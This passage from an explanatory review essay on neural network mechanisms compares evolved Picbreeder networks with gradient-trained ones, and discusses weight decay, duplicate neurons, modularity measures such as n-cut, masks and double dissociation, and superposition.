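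(|a| − |w|)² ≥ 0, and therefore a² + w² ≥ 2|aw| = 2|p|

The penalty is smallest, at exactly 2|p|, when the two weights are the same size. The same holds when a is negative, except that the neuron then responds to negative x. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (Parhi and Nowak, 2023) gives the general result that in a network that minimises the loss plus weight decay, every relu neuron's input and output weights are the same size. For a neuron with several inputs or outputs, the lengths of the input and output weight vectors replace |a| and |w|.

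The table applies this rule to the three versions of |x|, and to the two ways of computing |x| and |y| together.

| Network | Sizes of the neurons' products | Lowest weight-decay cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, for \|x\| | 1, 1 | 4 |
| Duplicated, for \|x\| | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 4 |
| Patched, for \|x\| | 1.5, 0.5, 1 | 6 |
| Separate neurons, for \|x\| and \|y\| | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 |
| Shared neurons, for \|x\| and \|y\| | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 16 |

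Weight decay thus discourages the patch and, in this example, the entanglement. It can also remove the patch gradually, whereas the giraffe's detour has no gradual way out. If the first neuron overshoots by s and the second subtracts s, the penalty is 4 + 4s, so shrinking s steadily lowers the penalty without changing the output.

Duplicates that agree incur no extra penalty. Once their weights balance, training makes both copies grow or shrink in the same proportion, so a half-and-half split stays that way. The neuron relu(x − 7) does not last, because its output weight was already zero and weight decay shrinks its input weight towards zero as well.

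These results assume that weight decay applies equally to the input and output weights, that the neurons for |x| and |y| have no biases, and that the network has enough neurons for the clean version.

In *Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2025) discuss the same tolerance of extra neurons in networks with one layer of ReLU neurons. When the penalty is on the sizes of the products, some of the networks that fit the data with the lowest penalty can have arbitrarily many neurons. This changes if each size is first raised to a power below 1. With square roots, for example, the clean network has a penalty of 2 and the duplicated one about 2.41. Nakhleh and Nowak prove that with a small enough power, the network with the lowest penalty is also the sparsest, although they don't prove that gradient descent will find it.

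Ordinary weight decay may still leave fewer neurons in practice. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) cites experiments in which long training with weight decay switched off whole neurons. This is compatible with the calculation, because one of the networks with equal weight-decay penalties has few neurons, and training may arrive at it for other reasons.

### Learning to do nothing

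Noise also affects which of several equally good networks training produces. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, studied this in about the simplest task possible, outputting the input unchanged. Their main network has two layers without relus, and each layer adds its result to its input, much as a transformer's layers do. If all the weights are zero, both layers pass the input through and the network solves the task. It also solves the task if the first layer transforms the input in any reversible way and the second layer undoes it.

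With a single number as input, the first layer might multiply by 4 and the second by ¼. The researchers added random noise to the target outputs, so individual training examples kept pushing the weights even after the network had learned the task. For multipliers m₁ and m₂, the average squared size of these pushes is proportional to m₁² + m₂². That sum is about 16 for the pair 4 and ¼ but only 2 for the pair 1 and 1. During training, the weights first reached a pair whose product was 1, then slowly drifted towards pairs with smaller pushes. They ended either at 1 and 1, which is the clean solution, or at −1 and −1, where the first layer flips the sign and the second flips it back.

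Inputs with 16 numbers allow many more such detours. When the noise was equally strong in every direction, the first layer typically learned a rotation and the second reversed it. When the noise was uneven, the first layer also scaled each direction by the fourth root of its noise variance. For example, a direction with a noise variance of 1/16 should shrink by half in the first layer and double in the second. Weight decay brought the layers closer to the clean solution, but with uneven noise, no finite amount of weight decay should make them reach it.

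With even noise, weight decay usually removed the rotations. But when the starting weights were large, some runs ended with a reflection in the first layer that the second layer reversed. Weight decay couldn't remove it, because a multiplier that changes gradually from −1 to 1 has to pass through 0, where the layer destroys information that the other layer can't restore. The reflection therefore meets both conditions for a kludge, as the laryngeal nerve does.

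The detours disappeared when the researchers built each layer's weights as the product of two trainable matrices. The noise in one matrix's updates is then proportional to the other matrix, so the noise vanishes entirely only when both are zero. In versions with relus, the two layers' combined contribution was 0.80 to 0.87 times the size of the input when each layer had one matrix, and about 0.003 times when each had two. Both kinds of network reproduced the input with an error below 1%.

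This result makes it risky to generalise from the rotations to language models. In a transformer, each layer of neurons has one matrix before the relu or similar function and another after it, the arrangement that led to the clean solution. Arditi and colleagues also trained with a constant learning rate and unlimited fresh examples, without momentum or the adaptive methods that developers normally use. The study does show that training can settle on a needlessly complicated mechanism even for a trivial task, and that noise can push towards either a messy or a clean solution, depending on how the weights are arranged.

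### Does training prefer simple solutions?

Networks with more weights than they need could fit their training data in many complicated ways, but they often learn something simple. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes research that attributes this to a built-in Occam's razor, a bias toward simplicity in how weights translate into functions. In transformers, the bias is strong enough that researchers can construct noisy data from which the models fail to learn the right rule.

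This bias is limited evidence for clean mechanisms. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that researchers use several definitions of simplicity that aren't equivalent, and many of them describe what a network computes rather than how. For example, the clean, duplicated and patched versions of |x| all compute the same simple function.

The order in which a network learns things may affect its mechanism more directly. When the starting weights are small, training often alternates between long plateaus and sudden improvements, and the network becomes more complex at each improvement. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), mathematicians have proved this pattern for some simple networks, but not for the whole of training in deeper ones.

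Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, show how gradual learning can produce shared structure. They built a network with seven input formats and seven output formats, connected through one middle layer. The task was always to turn the numbers 1 to 4 into the same four outputs, but training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of formats. Ordinary gradient descent learned one shared solution, which also worked for the pairings left out of training. A simplified version of Muon, a faster training method used for DeepSeek-V4, learned all the components of the task at the same time. The resulting network did equally well on the 14 training pairings but had largely memorised them, and it failed on many of the others. So the training method can affect whether a network learns one shared solution or many separate ones, even when the architecture and data are the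 same.

Gradual learning could also leave behind machinery from earlier solutions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as data compression, in which a complex feature is worth its longer description only if it improves predictions enough. As training data grows, networks should therefore switch from simple shortcuts to more complex features, and their experiments support this. The experiments examine which features networks rely on. They don't establish whether the same switch happens within a single training run, or whether any of the shortcut's machinery remains.

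### The pressures that remain

The table returns to the evolutionary mechanisms from the previous section and gives the extent to which each should operate in gradient descent.

| Mechanism | In gradient descent |
|---|---|
| Tinkering | Partly present: changes are small and local, but all layers stay adjustable and there is no embryo to preserve |
| By-products | Present: many jobs share the same weights, and the loss penalises only side effects that worsen the output |
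| Constructive neutral evolution | Possible: agreeing duplicates cost nothing extra, so they can remain until other parts depend on them, though noise doesn't move weights in the same way as genetic drift |
| Paradox of robustness | Doubtful: a backup weakens the pressure to keep the original accurate, but mutations don't damage the original, and balanced duplicates shrink together |
| Changing goals | Usually absent within a stage of training |
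| Connection costs | Weak: weight decay charges for the strength of connections, not for their number or length |

Of the evolutionary pressures that produce kludges, those towards redundancy and by-products carry over best to gradient descent. Entanglement should be common wherever neurons are scarce, and it may go further than in organisms because each weight is always trained with the same other weights. Patches should be rarer when weight decay is strong and a smooth path leads to the simpler solution, but they can persist where that path is blocked, as the reflections did. The number of leftovers should depend heavily on weight decay, which also helps to remove memorised solutions during grokking, a network's delayed jump from memorising its training examples to solving new ones.

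## What did comparing evolved and gradient-trained picture networks show?

In the most direct comparison so far, evolved networks were much tidier than gradient-trained ones, even though the pressures alone suggest they should be at least as messy. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that people had bred to draw pictures with networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. The pictures matched almost exactly, but the networks' internal mechanisms had little in common.

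### Breeding pictures

The evolved networks come from Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016. A visitor saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and got a set of mutated offspring. Visitors could publish the pictures they liked, and others could breed from them. The site set no goal, so someone whose picture of an egg happened to turn into a teapot could start breeding teapots. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces one line of published pictures from a face to an eye, then a frog, then a car.

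A separate small network produces each picture. It takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel gives the whole picture. Researchers can draw any neuron inside the network in the same way, by colouring each pixel according to how strongly the neuron responds there. That single image shows the neuron's response to every possible input, whereas researchers can test a language model on only a tiny sample of its possible inputs.

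Some neurons apply a sine wave, which makes repeating patterns. Others apply a bell curve, which gives the same value for x and −x and so produces left-right symmetry in a single step. Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, starts with very small networks. Its mutations change weights and occasionally add a neuron or a connection, so later features grow out of earlier ones. In the ancestry of Picbreeder's best-known skull, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, and a face with eyes and a mouth came before anything that looked like a skull.

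### Training a second network to draw the same skull

The evolved skull network has irregular wiring, with many connections that skip ahead. Kumar and colleagues first gave this wiring random weights and trained it by gradient descent, but all three attempts got stuck without reproducing the skull. They then converted the evolved network to ordinary layers. They sorted the neurons by order of computation, put neurons that can be computed at the same time in the same layer, and replaced each skipping connection with a chain of neurons that copy a value forward. The converted network performs exactly the same computation as the original.

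For the comparison, Kumar and colleagues built a network with the same layers and the same mixture of neuron rules, gave it random starting weights, and allowed every connection between neighbouring layers. They then trained it for 100,000 steps of gradient descent to match the skull's 65,536 pixels. Each step used all the pixels, so random sampling added no noise. The loss measured only colour error, and the training settings they list don't include weight decay.

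### What the neurons looked like

In the evolved network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers and persist to the end. Some neurons correspond to the overall shape of the skull and others to the eyes, nose or mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct patterns, and its other neurons just carry these forward. In the trained network, the two halves of the skull don't match until the output, after 12 layers of irregular patches. Many of these patches contain fine detail that looks little like a skull.

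Two other pictures gave similar results. The trained butterfly network encodes the left and right wings separately. The evolved apple network builds the stem and the body separately and combines them later, while the trained one mixes apple, stem and background in nearly every neuron.

Kumar and colleagues found what they call a fractured entangled representation in the trained networks. A representation is the way a network encodes something in its intermediate results. It is fractured if the network splits one concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts, and entangled if behaviours that should be independent influence each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network encodes each concept once and reuses it, and keeps independent concepts apart. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends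 to produce fracture and entanglement, and they see signs of both in language models too.

Fracture differs from redundancy because machinery that draws the left half of a skull can't replace whatever draws the right half if that fails. The ablation test for redundancy could therefore make a fractured concept look like two healthy modules.

### Changing one weight at a time

The researchers also swept individual weights, changing one gradually while keeping the rest fixed and redrawing the picture at each step. In the evolved skull network, one weight opens the mouth and another makes an eye wink. In the evolved apple network, a single weight swings the stem from side to side. Sweeps of the trained skull network distort the picture and almost always break its symmetry. In the trained apple network, some weights change the apple's size, but they also change the stem. Kumar and colleagues chose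 the sweeps they printed to show both kinds of network at their best, and they have released all the others.

A network could represent a concept cleanly in a combination of neurons rather than in a single one, so the researchers recombined each layer's neurons into the patterns that account for most of the variation in their responses. The trained skull network then looked slightly more organised, but still far less organised than the evolved one. When they varied random combinations of weights, the evolved network's image again changed coherently, while the trained network's didn't.

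Networks with only relu neurons were messy too. In the relu version of the skull, many neurons show a skull shape covered in fine-grained clutter, which cancels out by the end. Patches may cause some of this cancellation, but Kumar and colleagues didn't run the ablations that would identify them.

### Is the trained skull network a kludge?

One condition for a kludge is that a simpler solution exists. This is unusually certain for the trained network, because the weights of the simpler, evolved network would fit into the same layers and neurons.

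It is less clear whether a history of patching explains the mess. Kumar and colleagues argue that the order of learning matters. On their account, gradient descent worked on both halves of the skull at once, before the network had any symmetrical pattern to build on, so it learned each half separately and would have had difficulty merging them afterwards. But the clutter could also have been there from the start, because twelve layers of random weights produce complicated patterns before any training. Without weight decay, there is little pressure to remove a pattern that later layers already cancel. Images of the neurons at several points in training could help distinguish these explanations.

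The task also did not push gradient descent toward the tidy solution. Every pixel was in the training data, so there were no new inputs on which learning the two halves separately could cause a mistake. A single picture of a skull contains no information about how mouths open. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that even the most compact description of the skull might leave out the features that let it wink or open its mouth.

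### Evolution, or search without a target?

Picbreeder's visitors had a reason to prefer networks that vary well. If most mutations ruin a picture of a skull, its breeder has little worth choosing, whereas a network whose mutations change the mouth or the eyes offers useful variants. A weight sweep is much like a mutation, so it tests the evolved networks on a trait that breeding favoured. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) gives the same explanation for why Picbreeder's networks are tidy. The visitors' changing interests may also have helped. A line of pictures could change its subject and keep its symmetry, which resembles the switching between related goals that made Kashtan and Alon's networks modular.

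Kumar and colleagues themselves doubt that the choice between evolution and gradient descent explains the difference. They cite a 2011 experiment in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley ran NEAT with Picbreeder's pictures as fixed targets and no people choosing. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues treat this as a hint of fracture. The result can't support much more than that, because a larger network isn't necessarily a fractured one.

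| | No fixed target | A fixed picture as target |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Picbreeder: largely unified and factored | Larger networks than Picbreeder's, possibly fractured |
| Gradient descent | No established method | Fractured and entangled |

The skull experiment compares the top left of this table with the bottom right, so its two networks differ in both training method and kind of search. One network also grew from a small one, while the other was full-sized from the start. The mixture of neuron rules can't explain the result, because both skull networks had it.

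Having no fixed target doesn't guarantee a tidy design either. Natural evolution has no final goal, and it produced the laryngeal nerve as well as the symmetrical body plan, which Kumar and colleagues compare to Picbreeder's early discovery of symmetry.

### Wiring and depth

Some of the tidiness comes from the wiring. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of an evolved network in its layered form, randomised the weights, and trained them with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. With the right settings, many neurons became symmetrical, but training never recovered the evolved solution.

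Do and colleagues also tried to tidy up fully connected networks after training. Their method finds pairs of neurons in the same layer whose images are very similar, deletes one of each pair, retrains the network and repeats. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining neurons showed clearer shapes and more symmetry. Standard pruning methods that left a similar number of weights didn't have this effect, so it seems to come from removing duplicates rather than from shrinking the network alone. Weight decay can't be relied on to remove duplicates, since duplicates that agree don't increase its penalty.

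For the skull, the tidy structure appeared with 12 layers but not with 11 or 13, and the best depth differed from picture to picture. It did not appear when a single network had to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple, even after the same pruning.

To measure tidiness, Do and colleagues slightly changed each nonzero weight and had a small AI vision model compare the pictures before and after. The three standard pruning methods scored 0 on every picture, and theirs scored higher, with a low of 0.05 on the skull. It is hard to know what these scores mean, so the images of the neurons are better evidence. According to the main text, a weight counts in the network's favour if the changed picture still shows the same object. But the instructions they print for the vision model are to judge whether the picture has changed meaningfully, with turning into a different object as an example of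 a meaningful change.

Their explanation for the fragility is that extra neurons and layers create many more messy solutions than tidy ones. In a small test with three stripe patterns, tidy solutions were most common in networks six neurons wide and rarer in wider ones. The mathematics is less convincing, because according to the text nearly all solutions at the best size should be tidy, but the share given in an appendix table is 0.26%. If the general idea is right, networks can become messy from having too much room as well as too little. The networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* had so few neurons that different features had to share them, whereas a network with spare neurons has room for several versions of the same feature.

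### AI models as breeders

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its visitors with AI models that can interpret pictures, mostly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each run had 2,000 breeding sessions of 20 generations each. The models often bred dozens of slight variations on one form, and their pictures changed in smaller steps along each line of descent than people's did. The models also had less freedom than the original visitors, because the researchers instructed them to evolve pictures of familiar objects.

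Earle and colleagues swept the weights of a network from one run that had produced a skull. They displayed the weights that altered the picture most, and even then it changed fairly smoothly and mostly still looked like a skull. But they found no weight that neatly opened the mouth or closed an eye. So a network may be able to tolerate small changes to its weights without humans choosing the pictures, though human choice may still matter for dividing a face into parts people recognise.

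This is a single skull, and it is cruder than the original. Earle and colleagues also note that it came from NEAT, so comparing it with a gradient-trained network still mixes the effect of the algorithm with that of the choosers. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the butterfly comparison and made gradient-trained networks tidier with a trained penalty on irregular patterns. This suggests that open-ended search may not be essential.

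### Tidy for some changes and not for others

Lehman and Stanley tested whether the difference affects later learning. They retrained skull networks on only part of the picture, moving that part towards an open mouth and back 30 times, and measured the damage to the rest. The evolved network kept the face intact, while the gradient-trained networks gradually corrupted it, even after a search for the settings that worked best for them.

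A network can have this advantage without evolving. Lehman and Stanley also built networks by hand around the clean, two-neuron version of |x|. They retrained these networks only on positive x, lowering the target slope from 1 to 0.25 and raising it again in small steps. The networks' output for negative x stayed largely correct, whereas networks that had learned |x| by gradient descent lost the negative side much faster.

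The advantage disappeared when the change didn't suit the structure. Retraining towards a saw-tooth wave damaged the hand-built networks more than the trained ones, and painting an X on one side of the skull badly damaged both evolved and trained networks. Trained networks forgot much less when the change was one any such network can make by scaling its final layer. A network can therefore be tidy for some changes and not others, and Picbreeder's visitors selected for changes that people find meaningful.

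Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of gradient descent. Lehman and Stanley added spare neurons to every layer of the evolved networks, connected so weakly at first that the pictures stayed the same, and then repeated the partial retraining. The more neurons they added, the more the networks forgot, on every picture they tried. They attribute this to gradient descent turning the spare neurons into new features that don't fit the existing organisation. They measured the forgetting but not the features. Still, the networks all began with the same tidy mechanism, so the difference in forgetting can't come from evolution or from the random starting weights of a fully trained network.

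## Do trained networks divide into modules?

The answer depends on what counts as a module, because a network can be modular by one definition and not by another. Researchers have looked for groups of neurons that are strongly connected to each other, sets of weights that are necessary for one task but not for others, and directions in a network's activity that can be removed separately.

### Clusters in the wiring

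Early studies often ignored what a network does and looked only at its weights. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated each neuron as a point and each weight as a link, with a strength equal to the weight's size regardless of sign. An algorithm then divided the neurons into groups, usually 12, so that as little connection strength as possible ran between groups. They scored each division by its n-cut:

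n-cut = W₁/V₁ + W₂/V₂ + … + W₁₂/V₁₂

V is the total connection strength attached to a group's neurons, and W is the part of it that leads to other groups. A low n-cut means the groups are well separated.

A network with a few large weights and many small ones might score well by accident, so the researchers also shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the result. Trained networks often scored better than their shuffled versions. All six large photo-recognition networks in the study beat 99 out of 100 shuffles.

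The margins could be small, though. In networks that read handwritten digits, the researchers removed 90% of the weights and divided the neurons into 10 groups. About 71% of the remaining connection strength ran between groups, compared with 74% after shuffling. Training with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, lowered the share to 67%. These groups are far from being parts that could be removed with little effect on the rest.

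Filan and colleagues removed weights because a cost on connections had made Clune's evolved networks modular. Removing weights had less effect on their networks, and it left small image networks of another type no more modular than shuffled copies. Penalising the squares of the weights, which is closely related to weight decay, had irregular effects and sometimes reduced the networks' advantage over shuffled copies. That advantage was larger for networks that had to add two digits shown side by side than for networks that saw the same digit twice, presumably because adding lets each half of the picture have its own neurons.

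A cluster doesn't necessarily have a distinct function. In a follow-up, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) ablated clusters one layer at a time and compared each with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Clusters were disproportionately likely to be important to the network's performance, but they weren't always more important on average than the random groups.

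Clustering can also miss modules. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) explains that Louvain, a standard clustering method, tends to split them. A module in a layered network spans several layers but has connections only between neighbouring ones, so it is more sparsely connected than the clusters Louvain is designed to find.

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), networks kept the paths from different inputs separate when the noise in each neuron grew with its activity. But a linear network that only had to copy its inputs kept these paths mixed, even when the noise grew strongly with activity.

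### Masks that isolate one task's weights

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) identified modules by their function rather than their connections. They trained a network on a whole problem, froze its weights, and gave each weight an on-off switch. They then trained only the switches on examples of one subtask, with a penalty that turned off any weight the subtask didn't need. The weights still on were that subtask's module. To find out whether other subtasks also needed those weights, they reversed every switch and tested the network with only the remaining weights.

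In one experiment, the network had to compute a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each answer. Each sum had its own inputs and outputs. The researchers presented the sums one at a time, so a single adder could have done both.

| Weights switched on | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those selected for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those selected for a + b | 20% | 94% |

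Masks trained on c + d showed the reverse. This is a double dissociation, meaning that removing either part harms only the job that part does. The network therefore had two modules, but it had also learned addition twice. Like the two halves of the gradient-trained skull, the copies can't replace each other.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that sharing weights is hard because the network has to route data to them. To reuse an adder, for example, it would have to bring the second pair of numbers to the same neurons in the same format, using weights that also transform the numbers on the way. When they trained one network on a series of digit-reading tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled, it shared few weights between tasks until it ran out of unused ones. Networks that learned both addition and multiplication, with the same inputs and outputs for each, shared more weights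 near the input and output than in the middle. Sharing seemed to depend more on where data entered and left the network than on how similar the tasks were.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, later applied masks to larger image and language networks. In one task, a network had to pick which of four images broke a two-part rule, such as one shape being inside another and touching it. Many networks handled the two parts with separate sets of weights, and ablating one set left the network's ability to compute the other part largely intact, though the separation was usually imperfect.

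### How two neurons can share two separate jobs

A network can keep two jobs apart even when every neuron takes part in both. Suppose one job depends on a number a and another on a number b, and two neurons carry them like this:

n₁ = 0.8a − 0.6b

n₂ = 0.6a + 0.8b

Later layers can recover both numbers exactly, because a = 0.8n₁ + 0.6n₂ and b = −0.6n₁ + 0.8n₂. On a graph with one neuron's activity on each axis, a and b have their own perpendicular axes, tilted 37 degrees from the neurons' axes. The table shows what later layers recover when a is 5 and b is 10.

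| Removed | Recovered a | Recovered b |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 10 |
| Neuron 1 | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| Neuron 2 | −1.6 | 1.2 |
| The direction for a | 0 | 10 |
| The direction for b | 5 | 0 |

Removing a direction means converting the neurons' activity into a and b, setting one of them to zero, and converting back. Removing either direction damages only one job, while ablating either neuron damages both.

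The network that computed |x| and |y| with shared neurons has the same property. Those neurons represent x and y in perpendicular directions, so removing the direction for x leaves |y| correct. Separate neurons would compute both values more simply, so a network can have modules of this kind and still be needlessly complicated.

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) proves that, for a class of brain-inspired models, using separate neurons for different quantities is optimal if every combination of the quantities' highest and lowest values occurs in the data.

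### Three levels of modularity

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) defines three levels of modularity, from strictest to loosest. Unit-level modularity requires each job to have its own neurons. Orthogonal modularity requires each job to have its own directions, perpendicular to those of the other job, so that a rotation can line them up with separate axes. Linear modularity also requires separate directions, but they need not be perpendicular. For example, if two neurons have activities n₁ = a + b and n₂ = b, where a and b are the signals for two jobs, no rotation fully separates a from b, but subtracting n₂ from n₁ does. The linear map that separates the signals may stretch some directions more than others, up to a limit.

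At each level, their search divides a network's activity into one part for each job and a remainder. It looks for parts that each contain enough information to do their job. The researchers then run the network on new trials, remove one part at every time step, and measure accuracy on both tasks. They summarise the results in a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(0, min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the drops in accuracy on the task each removal is meant to impair, and c₁ and c₂ are the drops on the other task. The index is zero unless the smaller of s₁ and s₂ exceeds the larger of c₁ and c₂.

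In one experiment, ten networks had to judge either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue. Their normal accuracy was 0.872 on both tasks.

| Removed part | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Colour | 0.846 | 0.558 |
| Remainder | 0.724 | 0.720 |

The intended losses are 0.364 and 0.314 and the unintended ones are 0.036 and 0.026, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. That is a strong result for this task, because a network reduced to guessing would still be right half the time and so would lose only 0.37 in accuracy. The result required a general linear map, since the index stayed near zero for neurons and for rotations. Removing the remainder harmed both tasks about equally, so the two tasks also shared some machinery.

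The main experiment used recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each time step. Each had 256 neurons and learned 11 tasks. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of relu, and others used tanh, which maps every number to between −1 and 1. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues found specialised groups of neurons in softplus networks but not in tanh networks. Saha and colleagues tested two tasks with no steps in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger.

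| Level | DDI in softplus networks | DDI in tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A search for a better way to sort the tanh neurons raised their unit-level index only to 0.08. The tanh networks therefore had separable machinery for the two tasks, but none of the neuron selections tested isolated it well. The difference between the two kinds of network suggests that the rule each neuron applies to its input affects whether modules correspond to sets of neurons.

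### Could a flexible search find modules anywhere?

256 neurons allow so many possible directions that a search might split any network in two. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how serious this problem can become. It studies a common test of whether a network follows a proposed algorithm, in which researchers translate the network's activity into the algorithm's steps, change a step, and check that the output changes as predicted. The paper proves that if the translation can be as complicated as necessary, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm fits any network that solves the task. Non-linear translations reached 100% accuracy on this test even in language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. Linear translations came close to that only in a fully trained model.

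Saha and colleagues avoid the worst of this by allowing only linear maps. They tested whether linear maps are flexible enough to create modules by themselves. For each of the ten motion-and-colour networks, they tried 100 random maps with the same amounts of stretching as the learned one. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the learned maps in this test. When they repeated the search with the correct answers shuffled between trials, the average was 0.01.

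Another control used real tasks that overlap, such as comparing two stimuli shown together and comparing two stimuli separated by a delay. Even with the best result from every linear setting the researchers tried, the index reached only 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.00 in tanh networks.

This last control is especially useful because the search favoured high scores. During training, it kept whichever version did best on a rough estimate of the index, and the 0.47 for tanh networks is the highest value from all the linear settings. The overlapping tasks went through the same selection and produced almost nothing, so selection alone can't explain the 0.47. The random maps and shuffled answers are less direct evidence about that figure because they come from the motion-and-colour networks.

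The overlap between tasks also limits the conclusion. The tanh networks have separate modules for two tasks with nothing in common, but not for tasks that share a step. A tidy network could show the same pattern. It would use one comparison module for both comparing tasks, so it would score low on a test for a separate module per task.

### Pictures and sentences

Saha and colleagues also looked for separate directions for content and style in image networks. They trained their maps on 800 photographs, each redrawn in 800 artistic styles, and tested them on 100 new photographs in 100 new styles. Each test image therefore shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99.

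They took each image's 99 nearest neighbours within the style part and within the content part, and counted how many matched the image in style and how many in content. They didn't ablate anything in these networks. In Swin-Base, an image-recognition transformer, the neighbours in the style part included 16 times as many style matches as those in the content part, and the neighbours in the content part included 5 times as many content matches as those in the style part. When each part had to consist of whole neurons, both ratios were close to 1. Results were similar in most of the other image networks, but not in the ResNet family, where style matching was weak at every level.

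A similar test separated grammar from meaning in language models. The scores below are for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. A score of 1 means only the intended part found the matching sentence, and 0 means both parts did equally well.

| Level | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| General linear map | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Controls again suggest that the search did not create the modules. Shuffling the labels lowered the content and style ratios in Swin-Base to about 1. The method also failed to separate a handwritten digit's exact shape from its identity, as it should, because the shape determines which digit it is.

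Still, retrieval is weaker evidence than ablation, because it shows that two kinds of information are separable but not that the network uses them separately. In the motion-and-colour networks, a single direction predicted the strength of the motion well and another did the same for colour, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The retrieval controls also didn't include an untrained network, so some of the separation between content and style could come from the images or the architecture rather than from training.

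Researchers also have to choose the two functions before they start. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) introduces a method that divides a network's activity into groups of directions without researchers specifying what to look for. Most of the groups are interpretable, but the divisions aren't yet fine enough.

### Separate neurons in larger language models

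Larger language models do have some modules made of neurons. Han, Andreas and colleagues (*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, 2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference in answers and selected the 0.1% that contributed most.

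Replacing those neurons' activity with their activity on the other problem reduced accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The separation was sharpest for language, where accuracy fell by 20.4% within the domain and by less than 0.5% outside it. It was weaker for social reasoning, where the drops were 7.9% and 2.0%. In GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, only language was separate from the other domains.

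This is compatible with the GPT-2 XL result, because Han and colleagues put grammar and word meaning in the same domain. A model could have separate neurons for language and arithmetic while using the same neurons for grammar and meaning. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), an earlier comparison of five language models, found a less clear division. It reports little overlap between the circuits for language tasks and those for reasoning and factual recall, but also little overlap among the circuits for different language tasks. A circuit for one language task could still partly perform another, which hints that the circuits share some mechanisms.

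Han and colleagues argue that networks benefit from using separate neurons for different kinds of task, because learning one kind then does less damage to the others. They also note that training doesn't penalise active neurons, so modules can form without the energy constraints that brains face. But developers commonly train language models with weight decay, which penalises strong connections.

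Their method probably makes the models look more modular than they are. A neuron's score is the change in its activity between the two problems, multiplied by the effect of that change on the answer. A neuron that is equally active for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 scores zero, even if the model can't add without it. The comparison would therefore leave out most of the neurons that many kinds of task rely on in the same way.

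## Are single neurons arbitrary mixtures of unrelated jobs?

Even if a language model has separate neurons for arithmetic, each of those neurons could respond to several unrelated things. For most of the past decade, many researchers thought such arbitrary mixtures were normal. Studies from late 2026 suggest these mixtures are uncommon in current language models, at least when neurons fire strongly. There is less evidence for weak firings and for unusual text.

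The older view began with image networks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces it to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues about neurons that respond to many types of feature. In 2017, Chris Olah and others described a neuron that responded to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies, and suggested that neurons might be the wrong units for understanding a network.

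### Two features in one number

Superposition explains these mixtures as a way of saving space. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off on artificial data. Each feature, meaning one thing the network should represent, was a number that was often 0 and otherwise fell at random between 0 and 1. The network squeezed the features into a shorter list of numbers and then tried to recover them:

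h = Wx

x′ = relu(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of features, h is the shorter list, x′ is the network's reconstruction, W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of biases.

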